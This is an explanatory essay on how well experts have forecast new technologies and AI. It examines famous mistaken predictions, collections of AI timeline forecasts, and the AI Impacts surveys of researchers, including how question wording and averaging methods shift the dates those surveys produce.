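- In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
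- In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.
- In 1939, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". In December 1942, he started the first nuclear reactor.

The philosopher Toby Ord tells all three stories in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about risks to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky had used them in a 2017 essay arguing that there will never be a "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning a sign so clear that everyone agrees it is close. Aird (2020) replied to both in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. He agreed with much of their conclusions but thought the stories supported them less well than the two writers implied.

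### What Rutherford, Wright and Fermi meant

*Nature* reported at the time that Rutherford had warned people "who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations". The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing one particular method, reactions set off by protons from a new accelerator, which was a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. Szilard's idea relied on neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, so his warning was wrong only if he meant it to cover every method.

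Rutherford may not have been giving his real opinion either. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release the atom's energy before people had learned to live in peace. Ord mentions that Rutherford may have been hiding a potential weapon. In a footnote, Ord also concedes that historians dispute when Szilard had his idea, and that Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to release the energy, so the timing was not pure coincidence.

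The evidence for Wright's remark is his own speech to a French flying club in 1908, seven years later. He said fifty years in the speech, but his biographer Fred Kelly, quoted in O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors*, says Wright doubted on the way home from the 1901 trials that man would fly in a thousand years. The magazine Time also gives a thousand. Those trials had gone badly. According to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, the new glider had too little lift and never flew further than 389 feet.

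Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the remark, misremembered it or said it in frustration. Frustration seems most likely, since a tired man might well say "fifty years" or "a thousand" without estimating anything. In any case, the remark was private, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust experts' published forecasts.

Just over two months before the Wrights flew, a *New York Times* editorial put flying machines one to ten million years away. The writer got this figure by comparing engineers with the evolution of birds' wings. It was partly a joke, though the writer clearly thought that inventors were wasting their time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites the forecast but gives the figure as a million years.

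Fermi's prediction is the one that looks most different when examined closely. When someone asked what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Aird thinks Fermi may have been well calibrated but unlucky. Nobody can tell without a fair sample of his other forecasts. Fermi's ten percent was the chance that a chain reaction was possible at all, which depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Experiments that spring put the number at about two, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Yudkowsky recalls that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but says he no longer has the source.

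### How much such stories can prove

Besides citing anecdotes, Yudkowsky argues that researchers who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it", and that they feel the same way whether they are fifty years from success or two. The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed group knows, which may be far more than a typical expert knows. Experts also judge a problem's difficulty by today's tools, although later tools may make the problem easy.

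Aird's main objection is that writers picked these cases because they were failures. Suppose experts have published a thousand confident predictions about new technologies. If 99% of them were right, about ten would still be wrong, and the chance of there being at least three failures to pick from would be over 99%. If only 1% were right, there would certainly be at least three. Three chosen failures therefore hardly help distinguish these possibilities. Three failures in a random sample of three would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is one in a million if experts are right 99% of the time and 97% if they are right 1% of the time.

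Several readers answered Aird. One argued that Szilard's reaction made the story stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt the discovery. Another said it makes little practical difference whether an expert misjudges the odds or describes them misleadingly, because if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public can't learn from them whether AGI is close. The same reader added that even a 10% estimate meant Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one, so most of the relevant knowledge was still missing. A third doubted that the flaws Aird had found were worse than those of the average expert prediction of the twentieth century.

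Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, pointed out that selected cases can still set a lower limit on how often technologies come as a surprise, if the cases come from a small enough group. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of those technologies did. He also suggested checking how many of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection had surprised experts at the time. That sample would be fairer, though AI Impacts had gone looking for jumps. Aird accepted the point about a lower limit.

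The stories show that an expert's "not for decades" is no guarantee. To turn such a prediction into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how often predictions like it are wrong, and can't learn that from the stories.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One doubted that any system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 70%. The forecast held for its two years, but language models passed 90% in 2019, only months later. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's long-range confidence had no model of progress behind it. The researchers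 may also have been silent because they were careful and the question was hard. The one precise forecast was correct, but it gave no indication of how soon systems would pass the threshold.

### Dates that came too early

AI has a longer list of failed predictions in the other direction. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) traced many of the famous early predictions to their original sources. The table gives some forecasts by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking.

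| Who and when | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | within a generation |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

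A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. Good's central dates for AI were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, so he expected AI to be about equally far away throughout the 1960s. He gave ranges, unlike Simon and Minsky in the predictions here.

Simon's famous claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is weaker evidence than it looks. Writers usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the rest of the passage, in which Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Simon was still much too optimistic about what machines would be able to do, but he was not predicting that they would replace everybody.

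In the other quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life*, Minsky supposedly promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without instructions. The quotation is too unreliable to include in a record of Minsky's accuracy, but the forecast he published in 1967 was badly wrong.

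More broadly, Muehlhauser found that AI was not always over-hyped. He places the peak of optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job. By 1986 one of these was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, when they warned each other that expectations had risen too high. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined had only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from the years 1971 to 1992.

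The early optimism was far from universal. John McCarthy, another founder, was saying by 1977 that AI would take between five and 500 years and needed "conceptual breakthroughs". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. People who discount any current forecast on the grounds that AI has been "twenty years away" for seventy years are generalising from what a few founders predicted in the field's first fifteen years.

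More recent forecasts have also been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in large numbers. Hinton had based a forecast about the profession on one about reading images, which is only part of a radiologist's job. He later said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

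Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, which was also too early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it had not for programmers in general, and he had not originally specified whose code he meant. Anthropic has also officially predicted what it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, a forecast that is still open.

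Early dates attract investors and staff, which gives executives a reason to predict them, so their statements may reveal less about their beliefs than anonymous answers would. Their failed predictions are also easy to remember. A list of missed dates has the same flaw as the stories about Rutherford and Fermi, because whoever compiles it starts from the predictions that failed.

### Denials that were right about the methods

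The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's critique to be unimpressive, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and "for roughly the right reasons". Researchers at the time wrote programs that followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities, and these programs did not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misreported his arguments.

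Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day. Anyone who took the broader wording as a forecast was misled, because neural networks run on digital computers and now recognise images and translate languages, which the programs he criticised could not do well.

James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reported on AI for the British government in 1973. His central objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to consider, and with twenty steps it has 10^20. He concluded that methods that solved toy problems by searching would fail on real ones. He was right about most of the methods of the time, which, according to histories of the field, worked only on carefully simplified problems. But his argument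 didn't show that every other method would fail too. The government used the report to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and restored the funding in the 1980s.

Other doubters were more careful about dates. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". This was correct, and it left later decades open. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He had also suggested that recognising patterns might take a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. Neural networks fit that description quite well, although they run on fairly conventional chips.

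Shannon, Dreyfus and Lighthill all had good reason to say that existing methods would not be enough. They had much less evidence about when better methods would arrive, and the same applies to critics of current AI. A critic may be right that language models will never learn as flexibly as people do, and still have no good reason to think that a better learner is decades away.

It is harder to say whether a forecaster in the 1960s could have picked out the right critics. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed optimists like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours and spent most of that time talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon. He admits he can't know this, because he reads Dreyfus already knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

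At least one outsider, John Pierce, resisted. He was a research director at Bell Labs and no expert on computers. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of AI was "almost completely false", and Pierce said he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

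### Computer Go

The board game Go is a cleaner test than AGI because everyone agrees on what winning means. Go was much harder for computers than chess, since a player has far more moves to choose from and it is difficult to tell from a position who is ahead. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. Less than twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

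Many people described this as a decade ahead of expectations. Brundage (2016) disagreed in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee began. The ten-year figure came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier Go programs. But Brundage could find no systematic attempt to collect expert opinion, and other experts had been less pessimistic. A year before AlphaGo's victory over Fan became public, he asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling answered five years at most.

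Hiroshi Yamashita made a more accurate prediction than Coulom by extrapolating the recent improvement in Go programs. In 2011 he predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years, which was one year too early. Brundage concedes that the trend later slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. But just before DeepMind announced its result, programs from Facebook and an independent team were improving quickly by adding neural networks, as AlphaGo did.

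Hardware accounts for much of the rest. Go programs have Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 200-point rating lead wins about 76% of games, and one with an 800-point lead wins about 99%. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 on its weakest hardware to well over 3,000 on its strongest, a gap of more than 800 points, though the basic method was the same. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, while Brundage knew of no earlier program with more than about 36 processors and 64 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook.

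Brundage used the relation between AlphaGo's rating and the number of graphics chips it ran on to estimate the effect of longer thinking time in its coming match against Lee. He found that the extra computation alone might bring AlphaGo to about 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level. Given DeepMind's other improvements, he thought AlphaGo had a "very good chance" of winning, and it won.

His account of the earlier surprise relies partly on hindsight. He and a few others had called Coulom too pessimistic beforehand, but nobody had published a forecast that allowed for a company suddenly spending this much on Go. A forecaster could infer from trends in skill and hardware that a large enough effort would succeed within a few years, but would still have had to guess that Google, which owned DeepMind, would make that effort.

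Brundage also says that if DeepMind had waited ten or twenty years, better hardware might have taken the same method from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Forethought describes this effect for learning methods that researchers discover late.

### Ninety-five predictions in one spreadsheet

A systematic collection deals with part of Aird's objection, because the compilers try to include every prediction they can find. Researchers working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range.

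They reported four results:

1. Predictions differed enormously, often by fifty years or more.
2. People did not tend to expect AI just in time to save their own lives, as a popular theory held. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the predictor would live, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.
3. AI was often 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the other 33.
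4. Experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

The last result drew the most attention because it implied that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when AI would arrive, but it came from an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, in which 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". Several people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had sometimes explained their reasoning and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding between the two of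 them about what the data meant, and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data.

Sorting the predictors by occupation gives different results. Armstrong supplied the percentages in this table for Grace's post. The median dates cover predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median date |
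|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000, but they clearly differ. This difference doesn't prove that the experts know more. The two groups of researchers are themselves 18 years apart, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers an explanation that doesn't require either group to know more. If everyone's guess about AGI is equally noisy, and only the people with the most optimistic guesses choose to work on it, researchers in the field will be too optimistic on average.

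AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI, and by adding some missing entries. This left 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong and Sotala's dates stayed at 2030. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, apart from six made before 1980. All six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. This agrees with Muehlhauser's view that the founders' optimism was unusual.

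The cluster around twenty years doesn't depend on the misread column, since 34 of the original 95 predictions fall between 16 and 25 years whichever way they are divided. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that such a date makes the predictor's work sound important but is too far off for a failed prediction to embarrass them. But a sensible forecaster could give the same answer for decades. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is twenty years, and after a decade without success it is still twenty years.

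A forecaster using Davidson's method could not keep saying "twenty years", because the method requires updating on failure. In his formula, the chance of success reaches 50% after N + F − 1 more years, so each year without success adds a year to the median wait. Someone who does keep saying "twenty years" must either be ignoring the failures or believe that progress makes up for them, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

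A collection like this also can't show how often such predictions are right. Human-level AI did not exist when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, so every prediction in the spreadsheet had either failed or not yet reached its predicted date. The spreadsheet would have contained fifteen failures and no successes even if all the other predictions were exactly right.

The search did not remove selection entirely, either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had links to both of the later groups. A search that began with machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

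People who volunteer a prediction may also have more exciting views than those who don't. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this kind of selection makes median dates less than a decade too early, and that optimists' tendency to become experts makes median dates about two decades too early.

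Applying both corrections in 2015 would have moved the collection's median from 2030 to the 2050s. If the forecasters who now expect superintelligence between 2027 and 2030 are right, the uncorrected median was much more accurate. Its accuracy might be luck, because the individual predictions were so far apart that most of them must be wrong by decades.

In 2014, Armstrong and Sotala published *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which examines five cases in detail, including Dreyfus's criticism and the plans for the Dartmouth workshop. They again found experts overconfident, and concluded that explicit models did better than unaided judgement. The predictions about Go fit this conclusion, since Yamashita's simple extrapolation came much closer than Coulom's estimate. In their first paper, Armstrong and Sotala had warned that a model that assumes steady work is useful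 only if AI needs no new ideas.

### Forecasts with a one-year deadline

Since 2018, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has ended with predictions for the next year. Its authors grade them in the following edition without changing the wording. The report's accuracy page lists 69 predictions graded by the 2026 edition, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

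This is a much better sample than a list of anecdotes because it includes every prediction the authors made for the purpose. They grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. Partial hits leave the most room for generous grading, and five of the ten latest predictions were graded partial hits, while only two were full hits.

A hit rate of 48% is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event was. Someone who predicted only that nothing unusual would happen could score far higher while telling readers very little. Benaich's team chose fairly unlikely events, such as a particular benchmark being beaten or a particular takeover collapsing, so being right about half the time might reflect considerable skill. But the team gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure its calibration, and no other forecaster has predicted the same events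 for comparison.

The 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 were more accurate on some subjects than on others. Counting partial hits as half, they scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores rest on four predictions each, so one different verdict could move either score by 25 points. Yearly scores ranged from 44% to 75%, which is also about as much variation as chance would produce with six to ten predictions a year.

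Many of the missed predictions were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade conflict between the United States and China within a year, which happened by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over a billion dollars on training a single model, and that also happened after the deadline. Minsky and Hinton could likewise argue that their own forecasts were early. A grader still has to count such predictions as wrong, because the deadline was part of the prediction.

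A good record over one year doesn't show who is right about the longer term. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree mostly about what the next few years of progress will lead to, and no forecast that has already come due can test that.

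## Surveys of AI researchers

The predictions in these collections came from people who chose to make them. Survey organisers instead send the same questions to everyone in a defined group, including people who would never publish a prediction. They can also repeat the questions in the same words a few years later.

### Who answered

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

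The survey went to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The median for the 50% date was 2040 in the AGI group and 2048 or 2050 in the other three. In the AGI group 65% replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. That group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which pulled the overall median to 2040.

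AI Impacts began a larger series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016. AI Impacts contacts researchers who have recently published at leading conferences or journals (two at first, six since 2023). It defines human-level AI as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...", which is a higher standard than the philosophers'. It asks other respondents, chosen at random, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the first two response rates come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*.

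| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. The wider choice of conferences doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the four added conferences gave similar answers to the others.

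AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, in about 2050, so the forecast date got no closer despite a year of rapid progress. In Todd's view, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years.

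The response rate was 15%, so the results could be biased if people with unusual views reply more often. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. To reduce such bias, AI Impacts mentions only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation, pays respondents about $50, and sends reminders to those who don't reply, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied 84% as often as the average and expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. These biases look small compared with the effects of how AI Impacts words its questions and combines the answers.

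### From three numbers to one date

Half of the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The other half give their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts turns these into a single date in three steps:

1. For each respondent, find the curve F that makes the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² as small as possible, where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for year tᵢ. F comes from a family of curves called gamma distributions.
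2. For each year, take the average of all the respondents' curves.
3. Find the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The 2047 in the table is therefore a point on an average curve, and not the middle respondent's answer.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, however, the combined result hardly changed.

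The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 90% that a milestone will be reached by some year. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For a later year they give 60%, 95% and 99%, so the mean is 85% and the median is 95%. The median curve looks more confident because it starts lower and ends higher. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he compared.

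Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Statisticians sometimes recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, this method gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the results are 1.0% and 5.05%. However, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in a given year that they alone would determine the result.

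The table shows Adamczewski's results for the 2023 survey. (His recalculation puts the 50% date for all occupations at 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

| Answers used | Averaging method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A writer can truthfully cite 2047 or 2110, depending on whether they want experts to sound worried about the near future or relaxed. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. He prefers the bottom row, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The case for the mean is good, because a reader who can't tell which researcher to believe should give some weight to all of them. He is more confident that reports should give two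 points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of one date.

### Nearly the same question, decades apart

AI researchers' forecasts in 2023 depended on whether AI Impacts asked them for years or for probabilities, although a person with a settled view would give the same curve either way. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 20 years away. Others, asked for the probability within a given number of years, gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

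The effect also appears in forecasts of nearer events. Alexander gives an example from 2016 about classifying images. Researchers asked to name a year gave AI a 50% chance by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it 50% by 2026. In both cases, asking for probabilities at least doubled the predicted wait.

The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet respondents put the date for all occupations 75 years later than the date for all tasks in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

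Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations get different answers, but their preprint suggests several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may make automating every occupation seem harder. Some respondents may also not think of physical work until they read "occupation", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines instead of when the machines will be feasible.

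Some of these reasons would make the gap more sensible, but none makes it safe to pick one of the dates. Surveying thousands more researchers would reduce the random error in the average, which is already small, but not the 69-year gap. Averaging the two questions doesn't help either, because nobody knows which wording, if either, brings out better judgement. A government that expected full automation in 2047 would change its schools and pensions now, while one that expected it in 2116 could leave those changes to later generations.

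The most likely explanation for such large effects is that most respondents had no date in mind before they opened the survey, which takes about 15 minutes. Alexander points out that many of them work on subjects like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question in these terms. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% called the topic a particular interest.

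AI Impacts has also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they joined it and extrapolating at that rate. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This agreement gives some support to the nearer date, though the method assumes that the remaining distance is no harder to cover than the part already covered.

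### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but in 2016 AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay, and some of the predicted dates have passed. When Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023, they looked excellent. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one fell outside the respondents' 90% range. The respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year in which he judged that it could.

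The 2022 forecasts for the same milestones did much worse. By 2023, AI had already reached nine of them, all earlier than forecast, and eight so early that respondents had given less than a 10% chance of reaching them by then. Some of this was inevitable, because hardly any of the forecast dates had arrived, so almost no milestone could have been late. Still, a well-calibrated group should expect only about three of the 32 milestones to be reached that early. The eight were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine.

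Respondents even gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and all three of the survey's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander dates the first success to 2021.

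Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a problem AI had already solved. Alexander checked this by looking at the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. AI had not reached these when the researchers answered, so the assumption would have been correct, but the researchers still expected the milestones to take between four and ten years.

His explanation is that people choose a delay that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, a few years for easy things and several decades for hard ones, and give the same delay whenever they are asked. If so, forecast dates should move one year later for every year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as much as a constant delay would predict. The 2016 respondents may then have been lucky that progress matched the delays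 that sounded right to them.

Whether a forecast was right sometimes depends on the exact wording of the question. One Go milestone included the condition "training on only as many games as they have played", which the survey put at about 50,000 for the best human players. Respondents in 2016 expected this milestone in about 2024, and those in 2022 expected it in 2032. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 did not meet the condition, because AlphaGo had practised on far more games.

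A task counts as "feasible" if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab wants to. In the one clear failure Alexander found among the 2016 forecasts, respondents were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023. It had not, but the big labs may never have seriously tried.

The Go item is one of several that concern the speed of learning, and these are the closest the surveys come to a forecast about meta-learning:

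| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a new object after seeing one labelled picture | 2024 | 2027 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Play a random game at novice level in under ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 |

Over six years, three of these four forecasts moved at least six years later. Judging by their answers, researchers saw no net progress towards fast learning in a period that included GPT-3, the largest advance in learning to learn. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, which suggests that 2032 was too late for the third milestone. But those games are small turn-based puzzles, not a random selection of games, so the results don't settle whether it was.

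The 2016 survey also looks less accurate now than it did when Alexander graded it. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, while respondents to the 2022 survey expected this in 2037. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 2016 forecast was about forty years too late, an error nobody could have seen in 2023.

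### What respondents said about sudden progress

AI Impacts also asks about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and so speed up their own improvement. Respondents read a short argument that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and say how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even", or 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

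Respondents give more cautious answers when the question specifies a period. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years. Within thirty years, it was 50% in the 2016 survey and 60% in the two later ones. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given superintelligence a 10% chance within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited researchers among them gave 5% and 50%.

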